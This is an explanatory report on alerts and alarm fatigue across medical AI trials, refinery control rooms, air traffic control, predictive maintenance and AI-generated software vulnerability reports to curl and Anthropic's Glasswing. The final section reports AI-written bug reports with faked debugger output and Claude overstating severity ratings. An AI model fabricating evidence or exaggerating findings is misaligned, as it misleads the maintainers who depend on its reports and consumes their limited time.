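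Few trials of medical AI have been designed to measure deaths. Topol, in *when medical ai is lifesaving*, counted 88 published randomised trials in 2024 and found none whose main aim was to reduce mortality. The exception appeared that year. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of an AI that estimates the risk of death from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (2025) reports a later trial of an AI designed to detect a weakly pumping heart. Two other large trials tested alerts based on simple rules. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) covers a pop-up message about failing kidneys, and the SCREEN trial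 in Saudi Arabia tested an alert for possible sepsis.

| What the alert warned of | Deaths with the alert | Deaths without it | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of death | 3.6% | 4.3% | 90 days |
| Weakly pumping heart | 4.3% | 4.5% | 30 days |
| Kidney injury | 8.9% | 8.9% | 14 days |
| Possible sepsis | 3.2% | 3.1% | 90 days, in hospital only |

### An AI that reads heart tracings

The trial by Lin and colleagues comes closest to testing an unverifiable warning. It involved 15,965 patients and 39 doctors at two hospitals in Taiwan. The AI warned the doctor if a patient's risk score was higher than that of 95% of people in an earlier study. About a tenth of the hospital patients scored that high. A doctor could look at the same ECG as the AI and see no reason for the warning, and could confirm a forecast of death only by waiting.

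The risk of death was 17% lower in the group with alerts, and the data are compatible with a reduction of 1% to 30%. The benefit was mainly among patients with high scores, whose risk was 31% lower, as one would expect if the warnings were responsible. These patients also received more intensive care than high-scoring patients whose doctors got no warning. Lin and colleagues say they do not fully know how the alert reduced deaths.

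The effect is surprisingly large for a message. If the warnings caused the whole difference of 0.7 percentage points and went to a tenth of the patients, about one warning in 14 prevented a death within 90 days, a rate few drugs match. The true effect may well be smaller, since the result only just reached statistical significance. Many of the researchers may also profit if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system use the software. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review published in August 2026, covers no other randomised trial whose main result was a mortality benefit.

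In the 2025 trial, the alert did not lead to more ultrasound scans, which doctors would normally use to confirm a weakly pumping heart. In the alert group, 17.1% of patients had the scan, compared with 17.3% of the others. The alert therefore had little chance of affecting deaths, however accurate the AI was.

### True alerts that did not help

Wilson and colleagues tested an alert that appeared when a blood test showed a sudden loss of kidney function. Doctors often overlook this condition, so a reminder seemed likely to help. The alert was almost never wrong. Laboratory errors set it off falsely for only 11 of the 6,030 patients. Six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island took part, and the system generated 226,316 alerts, including the silent ones.

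Doctors responded to the alerts. They ordered a fluid drip for 38% of patients with visible alerts, compared with 35% of the others, and recorded the diagnosis for 70%, compared with 63%. But 21.3% of patients in the alert group got worse, needed dialysis or died within two weeks, compared with 20.9% in the other group. Kidney injury has many causes and no proven general treatment, as Wilson and colleagues point out, so an alert is of little use to a doctor who doesn't know how to treat the injury.

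Adding treatment advice to alerts has not clearly improved patients' outcomes. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, combined a kidney injury alert with recommended measures in a trial of 2,208 patients. Doctors diagnosed and treated kidney injury more often, but the patients' kidneys did not recover better. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. When alerts were used, kidney injury was less likely to get worse, but patients were no less likely to die.

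Two of Wilson's six hospitals were non-teaching hospitals, and more of their 765 patients died when doctors could see the alert. Within 14 days, 59 patients (15.6%) died in the alert group and 33 (8.6%) in the group without alerts. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance in a single comparison. The death rate in those hospitals had also been 8.6% during the two years before the trial, so the group without alerts did not have unusually few deaths.

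There are good reasons to doubt this finding, however. Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare the hospitals with one another, but they divided them into teaching and non-teaching hospitals only after seeing the results. Trying several ways of grouping data makes it more likely that a striking difference will appear by chance. They also could not explain the deaths by extra fluids, drugs, specialist consultations, the type of staff who received the alert, or the number of other alerts, which they used to test for alert fatigue. They suggest that the alert may have distracted doctors from more important care or pushed them to do something unnecessary, but they regard the finding as a hypothesis for further study.

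This hypothesis is unproven, but a true warning can do harm if it leads people to act badly or to neglect something else. The ethics boards had allowed the trial to proceed without patients' consent because an informational message seemed to carry almost no risk. People who design an AI's alerts may likewise assume that a true warning is at worst useless.

### A sepsis trial that depends on its statistics

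The SCREEN alert used no AI and went off when a patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. The trial took place in five hospitals, and its final analysis included 60,055 patients. *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* explains that the software ran on every ward from the start, but with its alerts hidden at first. Every two months, five more wards switched to visible alerts, in random order, until all 45 had them.

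This design lets a hospital introduce an alert everywhere and still test it. But patients with visible alerts enter the trial later, on average, than those without, so anything else that changes over time can distort the comparison. The trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, and the COVID-19 pandemic began partway through. Critical Care Reviews reports that 11.8% of patients in the group with visible alerts had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% in the other group.

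The raw death rates were almost the same with and without visible alerts. After adjusting for the ward and the period, the SCREEN researchers estimated that visible alerts had reduced deaths in hospital by 15%, with a plausible range of 7% to 23%. The adjustment is reasonable, since the later patients were probably sicker. But the whole estimated benefit depends on it, so modelling the pandemic differently could change the result.

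The estimated benefit also seems too large for how much care changed. It implies one death prevented for every 206 patients, or about 140 in all. Among the 4,299 patients with a visible alert, 81% received new antibiotics, compared with 72% of those with a hidden one. That is about 370 extra patients treated. If antibiotics explained the whole benefit, they would have had to save nearly two in five of these extra patients. Faster treatment of the others may have contributed, but these figures give reason to suspect that the true effect is smaller.

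Visible alerts may have had harmful effects too. Patients in the visible-alert group had higher adjusted rates of emergency calls for cardiac arrest, of new dialysis, and of a bowel infection that antibiotics can cause. In Sensible Medicine's *sepsis screening decreases mortality*, a doctor recalls expecting sepsis screening to lead to more treatment without helping patients. The extra infections fit that expectation, but the adjusted death rate does not.

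### What a trial needs

The number of cases a trial needs rises steeply as the outcome becomes rarer. Wilson and colleagues enrolled 6,030 patients to detect a one-fifth reduction in an outcome expected in about a quarter of them. The SCREEN researchers calculated that they needed 65,250 to detect a fall in deaths from 3.1% to 2.5%. If an alert halved a 1-in-1,000 risk of a bad outcome, a simple trial would need about 94,000 cases to detect the effect.

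The outcomes must also occur soon enough for researchers to measure them. Researchers who can't wait for deaths or disasters may instead measure something earlier, such as whether people acted on the alert. This is a poor substitute, because in the kidney trials doctors changed their treatment but patients did no better.

A trial of warnings needs many separate cases, so that people can act on a warning in one and not in another. Hospital patients are separate in this way, but two companies that rely on the same encryption are not, because publishing a warning to one alerts the other, and a single weakness would expose both. Hiding a warning is also acceptable only while people don't know whether it helps, so few would agree to hide a credible report of a serious danger from half of those at risk.

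Where these conditions hold, the same method could determine how often an AI should interrupt people. Researchers could randomly assign teams to different alert thresholds or alert budgets and see which teams suffer the least harm, including harm from problems the AI never reported. Direct measurements would then replace the assumed fatigue curves in the theoretical models.

A successful trial is evidence only for the system it tested. Epic replaced its first sepsis model after four years, and the second needed different thresholds in different hospitals. AI developers often replace their models within months, so a trial with 90 days of follow-up may outlast the model it tests. To keep the evidence current, someone would have to keep hiding a random share of the alerts and measuring the outcomes.

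## Alarms in control rooms, air traffic and predictive maintenance

Industrial engineers have learned about alarms mainly from accident investigations, alarm logs and the parts that mechanics remove. Hospitals can test an alert by showing it for some patients and hiding it for others, but a refinery can't easily do this because it has one control room and may have no explosions to count.

### Eleven minutes at Milford Haven

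On the morning of 24 July 1994, a lightning storm disrupted the Texaco oil refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Staff shut down most of the plant but kept one unit running. A valve in that unit was shut, but the control system showed it as open, and liquid backed up behind it. About five hours after the storm, a pipe broke, and around 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that the two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or 25 a minute. Even at five seconds per alarm, two people could not have read them all, let alone looked for the cause. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists the excessive number of alarms among the causes, along with screens that gave no overview of the process.

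Engineers call such a surge an alarm flood, and it can happen without a single false alarm. When a valve sticks, the level rises in one vessel and the flow drops in the next, and each change sets off its own alarm. At Milford Haven, the operators needed to know about the valve, but the only signal that showed its state was wrong.

### How many alarms an operator can handle

Two guides set limits on alarm rates. According to the control-system maker ABB, EEMUA 191, from an association of companies that use industrial equipment, first appeared in 1999, and the American standard ISA-18.2 followed in 2009. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), from the Safety Centre of Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers, combines their limits and explains the reasoning. An operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the plant respond. The long-term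 average should therefore be about one alarm per operator every ten minutes, and an average above two is poor.

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes, and it ends when fewer than five arrive in ten minutes. The operators at Milford Haven were receiving alarms at 25 times the rate that counts as a flood. A plant with one such flood a month could still meet the targets for the average alarm rate and for spending less than 1% of the time in flood, so ISA-18.2 also limits the busiest ten minutes to ten alarms. The IChemE Safety Centre points out that operators hardly need alarms when a plant is stable, and that most alarm systems fail during an upset.

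The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares EEMUA's recommendations with averages from several industries.

| | EEMUA | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms a day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 900 |
| Alarms in the busiest ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 | 180 |
| Alarms that stay on | 9 | 50 | 100 | 65 | 35 |

The daily averages were 6 to 14 times the recommended number, and the peaks were 18 to 35 times. Milford Haven's final rate, about 250 in ten minutes, was lower than the average peak in the power industry. Floods of that size were therefore fairly ordinary, and because they rarely end in an explosion, a plant can keep operating with them for years. Five years later, the Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) still said that meeting EEMUA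 191 could require a tenfold cut in alarms and that companies were struggling to achieve it. The limits have remained in place despite that difficulty, and EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) is the guide's fourth edition.

Hospitals exceed these limits by more than the table might suggest. Intensive care beds at UCSF averaged 187 audible alarms each per day, so a nurse with one patient received more alarms than EEMUA recommends for an operator running part of a refinery.

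### Deciding which alarms deserve to exist

Both guides define an alarm as a signal that requires the operator to act. Even an accurate signal can go into a log if it requires no action. The kidney injury alert that Wilson and colleagues tested might not have met this definition, since doctors had no proven general treatment to give.

Engineers apply the definition in a review called rationalisation. A team of specialists, advised by the operators, goes through the alarms one at a time, records why each exists and gives it a priority. At older plants, the team often finds that nobody knows why an alarm was installed. About 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. If most have high priority, either the plant is extremely dangerous or someone has set the priorities badly.

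A full review takes a lot of work, so many plants start with the "bad actors", the few alarms that repeat constantly. Some of these chatter, switching on and off because a measurement hovers around its limit. A short delay or a wider margin stops this. ISA-18.2 suggests that the ten most frequent alarms should make up no more than 5% of the total. Before changing the settings, engineers can replay the past month's log to see how many alarms the new ones would have produced. The replay can't show whether an operator would have missed something important, so the IChemE Safety Centre wants a hazard analysis before any large redesign.

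A developer could apply the same test to an AI's warnings by asking what the receiver should do about each kind. "Replace this encryption" passes, but "this code looks unusual" usually doesn't. However, rationalisation only works if someone can list the alarms in advance, and an AI that searches for new kinds of problem writes a new alert each time.

### Public health data with millions of points a day

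Listing every alarm is also impractical when the data are vast and keep changing. Delphi, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, monitors up to five million data points a day on cases, hospital admissions and deaths. Its reviewers look for outbreaks and data errors. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes how conventional alerts failed there.

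Delphi first tried an alert for any value unusually far from its recent average. If ordinary values follow a bell curve, even a limit of three standard deviations flags 0.27% of them, which is 13,500 alerts a day from five million points. At ten seconds each, one person would need more than 37 hours to read a day's alerts. Delphi's system produced tens of thousands a day, and reviewers found little in them that made it worth continuing. They also could not tell whether a run of dull alerts meant a quiet day or a badly set threshold. Grouping the alerts hid important ones, because nobody knew beforehand which grouping would be useful.

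The reviewers gave up on the alerts and spent 120 weeks inspecting the data by hand, guided by intuition and the news. They missed important events, especially in smaller regions. Abandoning the alerts changed what they monitored as well as how much, because they looked where they already expected trouble and where a warning system adds least.

Delphi replaced the alerts with a ranking. The new system scores each data point by how far it differs from what reviewers would expect, and lists the most surprising series first. Reviewers work down the list and stop when the events no longer seem worth their time. Maps and charts show whether neighbouring places have the same pattern, and filters remove series that score highly for uninteresting reasons, such as data that a provider no longer maintains.

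In a three-month test, reviewers recorded up to 49 events in a session, compared with one or two before, and recorded them 54 times as fast. The comparison is with manual inspection rather than with reading alerts. Reviewers were about five times as fast with the full system as with a bare ranked list that Delphi had tried earlier. By that measure, the ranking accounts for roughly an elevenfold gain, and the better screens for the rest. Delphi had only three reviewers, and they had helped to design the system. Nobody knew how many important events the data contained, so Joshi and colleagues could not show how many the reviewers still missed. They do show that the ranking kept people working, which the alerts had failed to do.

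### Air traffic controllers and the cry-wolf effect

Air traffic controllers also get false alerts, but in one study these did not seem to weaken their response to true ones. Their software projects the paths of aircraft and raises a conflict alert if two are about to come closer than the rules allow. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, analysed radar records of 497 such alerts at five US facilities and found that 47% were false. At facilities with more false alerts, controllers did not respond to true alerts more slowly or less often, and aircraft did not get too close more often.

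The journal version, *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), covers 495 alerts, of which 45% were false, with rates at individual facilities ranging from 28% to 58%. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the additional unanswered alerts were true. Ignoring a false alert is the right response, so a researcher who counted only unanswered alerts would have mistaken good judgement for alarm fatigue.

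Wickens and colleagues explain that controllers had often already changed an aircraft's course when the alert came, because they had seen the conflict developing on their screens. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, found the same habit when it examined 607 conflict alerts using voice recordings as well as radar data. When controllers responded to a conflict, they did so before the alert 67% of the time. They did not respond to 62% of the alerts at centres that handle aircraft between airports, or to 44% at facilities nearer airports. None of the unanswered alerts led to an operational error. The two studies may not be independent, since each covered five centres of the same type and Wickens commented on the earlier analysis.

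The share of useless alerts depends on what counts as useless. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) report figures of 62% and 44% in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, counting only alerts that received no response. The estimate in the 2007 study, 81% to 87%, also includes alerts where the controller had already acted. Many of these alerts were correct under the software's rules but gave controllers information they already had.

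If controllers kept responding to alerts because they could see the aircraft for themselves, they should respond less when a conflict is hard to see. The journal paper has some evidence that they do. When the paths of two aircraft made a conflict difficult to visualise, controllers were more likely to wait for the system to alert them (reliance) but less likely to act when it did (compliance). People who receive a warning they cannot verify are in a similar position, so this finding is less reassuring than the overall result.

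Being able to see the traffic doesn't always prevent distrust of alerts either. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots had a display of nearby aircraft but still complied less as false alerts became more common. They were also doing a task that resembled flying, which may have left them too little time to look at the display, much as the extra task in the chemical plant experiment led students to stop checking.

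The US alerts may also have been accurate enough to keep controllers' trust. At the worst of the five facilities, 42% were true, which is above the 39% at which people in the experiment by Getty and colleagues still responded quickly. With only five facilities, a modest cry-wolf effect would also be easy to miss.

Far less accurate alerts have produced a different response. Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, examined 315 conflict alerts from a system in West Africa over 11 months. Only two were valid. In 229 cases the software had received two slightly different positions for one aircraft and treated them as two aircraft about to collide. Of 26 controllers who answered a survey, 19 said they analysed an alert before acknowledging it and seven said they suppressed it. They blamed the frequency of the alerts,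 but the system produced only about one a day, so distrust is a likelier explanation than overload. No incident followed, perhaps because the controllers had other, accurate tools that warned them earlier.

Sometimes a whole air traffic control unit turns off or silences an alarm. *Deactivation of Safety Nets* (2024), published by the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA), gives examples. One European approach unit turned off its conflict alerts because technicians could not adjust them to the separation distances the unit used. A South American service silenced an alarm that sounded like a telephone and would otherwise have rung all day.

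In two countries in the Americas, a less drastic remedy lets air traffic controllers dismiss an early advisory by confirming that they are dealing with the conflict. If the aircraft keep converging, a second alert sounds that controllers can't suppress until the aircraft are safely apart. An AI could likewise let people dismiss a finding, then raise it again if the evidence gets stronger.

IFATCA also explains why it is hard to judge afterwards whether an alert was needed. Investigators would have to know what the controller knew and was thinking at the time. An alert that is useless to one controller may be necessary for another. And when a controller turns one aircraft away from another, nobody can observe whether they would have come too close.

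### Predictive maintenance, step by step

Maintenance engineers face this problem whenever they act on a warning. In predictive maintenance, sensors record signs of wear such as vibration, heat and pressure. Software compares the readings with those of healthy and failing parts to estimate a part's remaining useful life, ideally as a range of probabilities. If the part seems too likely to fail before the next planned stop, the software raises an alert. A technician may inspect the part first, or a planner may order a replacement and have the old part removed immediately.

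Suppose a company has 1,000 pumps, and a certain fault makes 1% of them fail each month. A failure in service costs $100,000, and a planned replacement costs $5,000 whether or not the pump needed it. The software detects 80% of coming failures and gives a false alarm for 2% of sound pumps. The table compares this fault with one that is 100 times rarer.

| Each month | Common fault | Rare fault |
|---|---|---|
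| True alerts | 8 | 0.08 |
| False alerts | 19.8 | 20.0 |
| Missed failures | 2 | 0.02 |
| Cost with no monitoring | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost if every alert leads to removal | $339,000 | $102,000 |
| Cost if a $200 inspection comes first | $246,000 | $6,400 |

For the common fault, removing every suspect pump saves two-thirds of the cost, even though only 29% of the alerts are true. For the rare fault, acting on the same software's alerts costs ten times as much as letting pumps fail. Applying the cost rule to the whole fleet shows that the company breaks even when about one pump in 760 would fail each month.

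The last row assumes that inspection always gives the right answer. In that row, the rare-fault monitor produces a small saving instead of a large loss, even though only one alert in 250 is true. The saving depends on technicians continuing to inspect after hundreds of checks that find nothing.

### The failure that nobody sees

The company could fill in this table only if it knew which alerts were true. A pump that has been removed can't fail in service, so the records don't show whether it would have failed. Someone who counted all 28 of the month's removals as prevented failures would report savings of about $2.6 million, four times the real figure. The software predicted neither of the two failures that happened in service, so someone who looked only at those would conclude that it doesn't work.

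Software retrained on records that label every removed part as failing also learns to repeat its false alarms. If developers leave the removed parts out, it learns only from the failures it missed.

In a 1978 study of airline maintenance, the mathematician Howard Resnikoff described the underlying difficulty. Planners most need data on critical failures, but maintenance is meant to prevent those failures, so the better a programme works, the less data planners have.

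Workshops test the parts they receive, which gives some evidence of whether the alarms were correct. If a test finds nothing wrong, the workshop records the removal as "no fault found". The alarm may have been false, but some faults appear only when a part is hot or vibrating, and others lie in the wiring or in a neighbouring part. Suppose the workshop's test detects 70% of the pumps that were about to fail and wrongly finds a fault in 10% of the sound ones. Of the month's 28 removed pumps, about 20 would come back with no fault found, and two or three of those would have failed. If the company returned all 20 to service, they would be about 12 times as likely to fail within a month as an ordinary pump.

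Stripping a part down reveals more than a quick test, because an engineer can measure cracks and worn surfaces directly. But most used parts show some wear, and a crack doesn't prove that the part would have failed before the next planned stop. The engineer therefore needs to compare it with other parts, which can include stripped-down parts that had no alert. In their 1978 guide to reliability-centred maintenance, Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap of United Airlines described how airlines examine parts that reach the workshop for other reasons and use their condition to decide how long similar parts can stay in service. Ideally the engineer doesn't know which parts had an alert, since knowing about a warning can make ordinary wear look serious.

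The most direct test is to leave some suspect parts in place and watch them closely. If 29% of alerts are true, ten randomly chosen flagged pumps would all survive the month only about 3% of the time, so ten survivors would be good evidence that the software is less accurate than its makers believe. This method resembles the hidden alerts in hospital trials. It is acceptable only where a failure does little harm, for example because a spare pump takes over automatically. For a part whose failure could kill someone, engineers can instead remove the part and run it to failure on a test rig, if the rig reproduces the conditions that wore it out.

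Technicians run a version of this test whenever they override an alert and leave the part in place, but they don't choose those parts at random. Experienced technicians will tend to ignore the alerts that look wrong, so the parts they leave will survive more often than the others would have, and the software will seem worse than it is. The bias may be smaller if they ignore alerts because they are busy. A company can tell these cases apart by recording why technicians overrode each alert, and it can avoid the bias by choosing at random which parts to leave.

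## Software flaws reported by AI: the record of 2025 and 2026

A software flaw is easier to check than a worn pump because the faulty code remains available for testing. Even so, AI-written reports of software flaws overwhelmed many of the people who received them in 2025 and 2026, first when most of the reports were worthless and again when most described real flaws. The record for curl is unusually full because Daniel Stenberg posted figures and complaints throughout.

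### Junk reports and the end of the bounty

Curl started a bug bounty in 2019. By July 2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for reports of 81 genuine vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). The project was then getting about two reports a week. About a fifth were "AI slop", and only about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. Three or four members of the security team spent half an hour to three hours each on every report, or 1.5 to 12 hours in all. With one report in 20 genuine, the team spent 30 to 240 hours for each genuine vulnerability. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

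Some of the junk reports appeared to include solid evidence. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of a talk by Stenberg, describes a May 2025 report of an attack on HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's transfer protocol. The report came with test code and output from a debugger, a tool that shows what a program is doing as it runs, but the function it named did not exist in curl and the debugger output was fake. A demonstration is therefore useful only if the receiver runs it instead of relying on the sender's account of what happened.

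The bounty paid $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. Stenberg thought this was why senders labeled every report critical. If an AI-written report costs a dollar to produce, the sender breaks even when one report in 500 earns the smallest reward, while curl spends at least 750 hours checking all 500. The cost rule fails here because the sender decides when to raise the alarm and someone else has to check the false ones.

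Stenberg tried to make senders more careful. He added a question about AI use to the submission form, but people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. Banned users could open new accounts. Public shaming helped somewhat. Others suggested charging a fee that curl would refund for a proper report, which would have penalized false alarms, but he thought this was hostile for a project meant to be open to everyone. According to his weekly email, *Daniel's week*, for 20 December 2025, curl received 12 submissions that week through HackerOne, a website for reporting vulnerabilities, and confirmed none. Good reports were still arriving that week, some by email.

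Curl stopped paying rewards for bug reports at the end of January 2026, as Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). It also moved its reporting to GitHub. Stenberg soon called that move a mistake in *curl security moves again* (2026), and curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March without the rewards.

### Better reports, and more of them

By April, junk reports were no longer a problem. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that the team was confirming 15% to 16% of them as vulnerabilities. That confirmation rate matched or beat the one in 2024, before the junk arrived, and many more of the remaining reports described real bugs.

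Ending the bounty may have had little to do with this. On 4 February Stenberg posted that early data suggested ending it might not make much difference. In April, maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend. A change in curl's rules can't explain the trend in those projects, so better AI models are a likelier cause.

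The improvement increased the team's workload. By late May curl was getting more than one report a day (Stenberg, *The pressure*, 2026). On one Thursday that month it got 18 within 24 hours, as many as it used to get in two months (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, 18 May 2026). If each report still took 1.5 to 12 hours to check, seven a week would take 10 to 84 hours, up from 3 to 24 the year before.

True reports also take longer to deal with than false ones. The team can close a false report once it finds the mistake, but for a true one it has to write a patch, work out when the flaw entered the code, and publish an advisory. Stenberg was spending almost all his days on this, and his wife voiced concern about his hours for the first time. He acknowledged that the team could ignore the reports, but its members felt responsible for software that runs on billions of devices. Few of the flaws were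 serious. The June release fixed a record 18 vulnerabilities, four of medium severity and 14 of low severity, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*.

### A month without reports

In June, Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that curl would not accept vulnerability reports during July. The team closed the HackerOne form and said it would ignore reports sent by email. Only customers with paid support contracts could still get help. Curl issues its own official vulnerability numbers, and the rules for issuers require a response to some critical reports within 72 hours. Stenberg said the body above curl in that system could handle an emergency.

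He describes the month enthusiastically in *What the bliss taught us* (2026). The maintainers felt relief within days and went back to working on new features and neglected documentation. One person wrote to his private address about a vulnerability, and he ignored the email. There were no emergencies. No company bought a support contract to keep its access to the team, which he took as a sign that commercial users weren't worried.

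An uneventful July is weak evidence that the pause was safe, because curl had published only two high-severity flaws since 2021 and most months would have passed without one anyway. Stenberg did not yet know whether attackers had gained an advantage, but he said he would be surprised if they had.

Not all the reports that curl turned away in July came back when it reopened in August. At one report a day, about 30 people would have had something to report in July, and the team feared a surge. Only seven reports arrived in the first week, one of them a genuine low-severity vulnerability, according to *Daniel's week* for 8 August 2026. Some finders may have lost interest or sent their reports later. If 15% of those 30 reports would have been correct, they covered four or five vulnerabilities that curl learned about late or not at all.

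Reports of serious flaws arrived in the autumn. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), Stenberg announced that curl would make its October release a few weeks early because of one high-severity flaw. If that report had come in during a similar pause, the team might not have read it for a month.

### Real problems with the wrong importance

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, in which about 50 partner organisations used its model Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May it had listed 23,019 suspected flaws in these projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. The table compares these with the 45 reports that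 Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent to curl in November.

| | Curl, November | Glasswing, May |
|---|---|---|
| Findings assessed | 45 | 1,752 |
| What the AI had claimed | Vulnerability | High or critical vulnerability |
| Who judged them | Curl's maintainers | Mostly firms working with Anthropic |
| Described a real problem | 41 (91%) | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| As important as claimed | 5 (11%) | 1,094 (62.4%) |

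In both the curl and Glasswing cases, the AI was usually right that a flaw existed but much less reliable about its severity. Most of the 40 curl findings that were not vulnerabilities were still bugs, and 493 of the 658 Glasswing findings whose severity rating was not justified were real but less serious.

An earlier scan of curl had a similar result on a smaller scale. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how Mythos reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in May. After several hours of work, Stenberg's team accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others concerned behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug. The scan also listed about 20 bugs that it did not call vulnerabilities, and barely any of these were false positives.

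The gap between 11% and 62.4% doesn't show that the AI did worse on curl than elsewhere. Curl's code has had years of testing, so few serious flaws remain for a scanner to find. The Glasswing figure covers only findings that the model had put in its top two categories, while the curl batch had no such limit. Anthropic also counts duplicates and problems that the maintainers won't fix as "true positives" (*About this dashboard*, 2026), and curl's team might have dismissed some of those. The curl batch had 45 findings, too few to give a precise rate for any other project.

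The 1,752 findings also may not represent the other 4,450 with the same rating. Anthropic applied the 62.4% to all 6,202 and estimated that nearly 3,900 were high or critical. If the 1,752 were a random sample, the percentage would be accurate to within about two points. But Anthropic doesn't say that it chose them at random, and reviewers may have started with the most convincing ones. If the rating were correct only half as often for the remaining findings, the total would be about 2,500. The same doubt applies to the later figures on the public dashboard, where Anthropic (2026) reports that by 2 November the firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidates and judged 94.2% valid. Reviewing a few hundred findings drawn at random from the whole list would give better evidence about the rest.

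### Severity inflation

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of findings that it has reported or plans to report. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, compared the ledger's severity ratings in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings.

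Some of this drop would occur even if Claude had no tendency to exaggerate. Anthropic prioritizes the findings with the highest ratings, and picking the highest of many imprecise ratings selects many that are too high by chance. Claude had rated only 27% of all its candidates in May as high or critical. Measuring exaggeration would also require checking the findings with low ratings and counting how many deserved higher ones. The maintainers' ratings are also a selected group, since they usually come from published advisories, and maintainers may not publish one for a trivial flaw.

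Anthropic had earlier reported much closer agreement. According to a summary by the AI company WaveSpeed, expert contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports. The later figures cover many more findings, and those in the ledger come from the people who maintain the code.

A flaw's severity is harder to settle than its existence because severity depends on facts outside the code, such as whether an attacker can reach the faulty part and how people use the program. Stenberg explains in *a CVE dispute* (2026) that even curl's own team doesn't know how people use curl, so it grades each flaw without taking that into account. Garrity also criticises Anthropic for publishing ratings without the factors behind them. A maintainer who disagrees with a "critical" rating can't tell whether Claude misjudged the likely damage or how easy the attack would be.

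Inflated ratings also don't help a maintainer decide which reports to read first. If nine in ten reports in the queue are rated "high" or "critical", the rating hardly separates them. The control-room guides, by contrast, reserve high priority for about 5% of alarms. A maintainer could learn to read Claude's "high or critical" as "about 50% likely to be high or critical", but would still have to open every report to find out which ratings were correct.

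### From a suspected flaw to a report

Anthropic's process begins with reproducing the flaw under controlled conditions. For an early finding in the Firefox browser, one Anthropic researcher triggered the crash on a separate virtual machine, and two others then confirmed it. They sent it to Mozilla, which makes Firefox, with a description and a proposed patch. By the time they had finished, Claude had found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla looked at a few more checked findings, then asked Anthropic to send all its findings in bulk without checking them first. A large organisation may prefer to do its own testing, but a volunteer with three hours a week doesn't have the time. GitHub's proof-of-concept rule leaves the testing to the sender.

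In outside triage, the next stage, one of six security firms reproduces the flaw again and gives it a new severity rating. If the flaw is real, the reviewers check whether a fix already exists and write a detailed report for the maintainers. However, most reports skip this stage. Of the 5,087 findings that maintainers had received by November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 directly, in some cases because maintainers asked for them. It warns that these may include false positives. The 94.2% figure therefore doesn't describe most of the reports that maintainers received.

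Some reports are also duplicates, and someone has to read every copy to recognise that they match. In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering that many of the findings it had reported repeated others it had already counted. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, called the kernel's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people find the same flaws with the same tools, according to Help Net Security.

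The last safeguard is pacing. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* promises to contact a project before sending it a large number of findings and to try to agree on a rate the maintainers can sustain, so the receiver helps to set the alert budget. Flaws that attackers are already using are exempt from the limit. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. If Anthropic and the maintainers disagree about severity, Anthropic will generally accept the maintainers' view.

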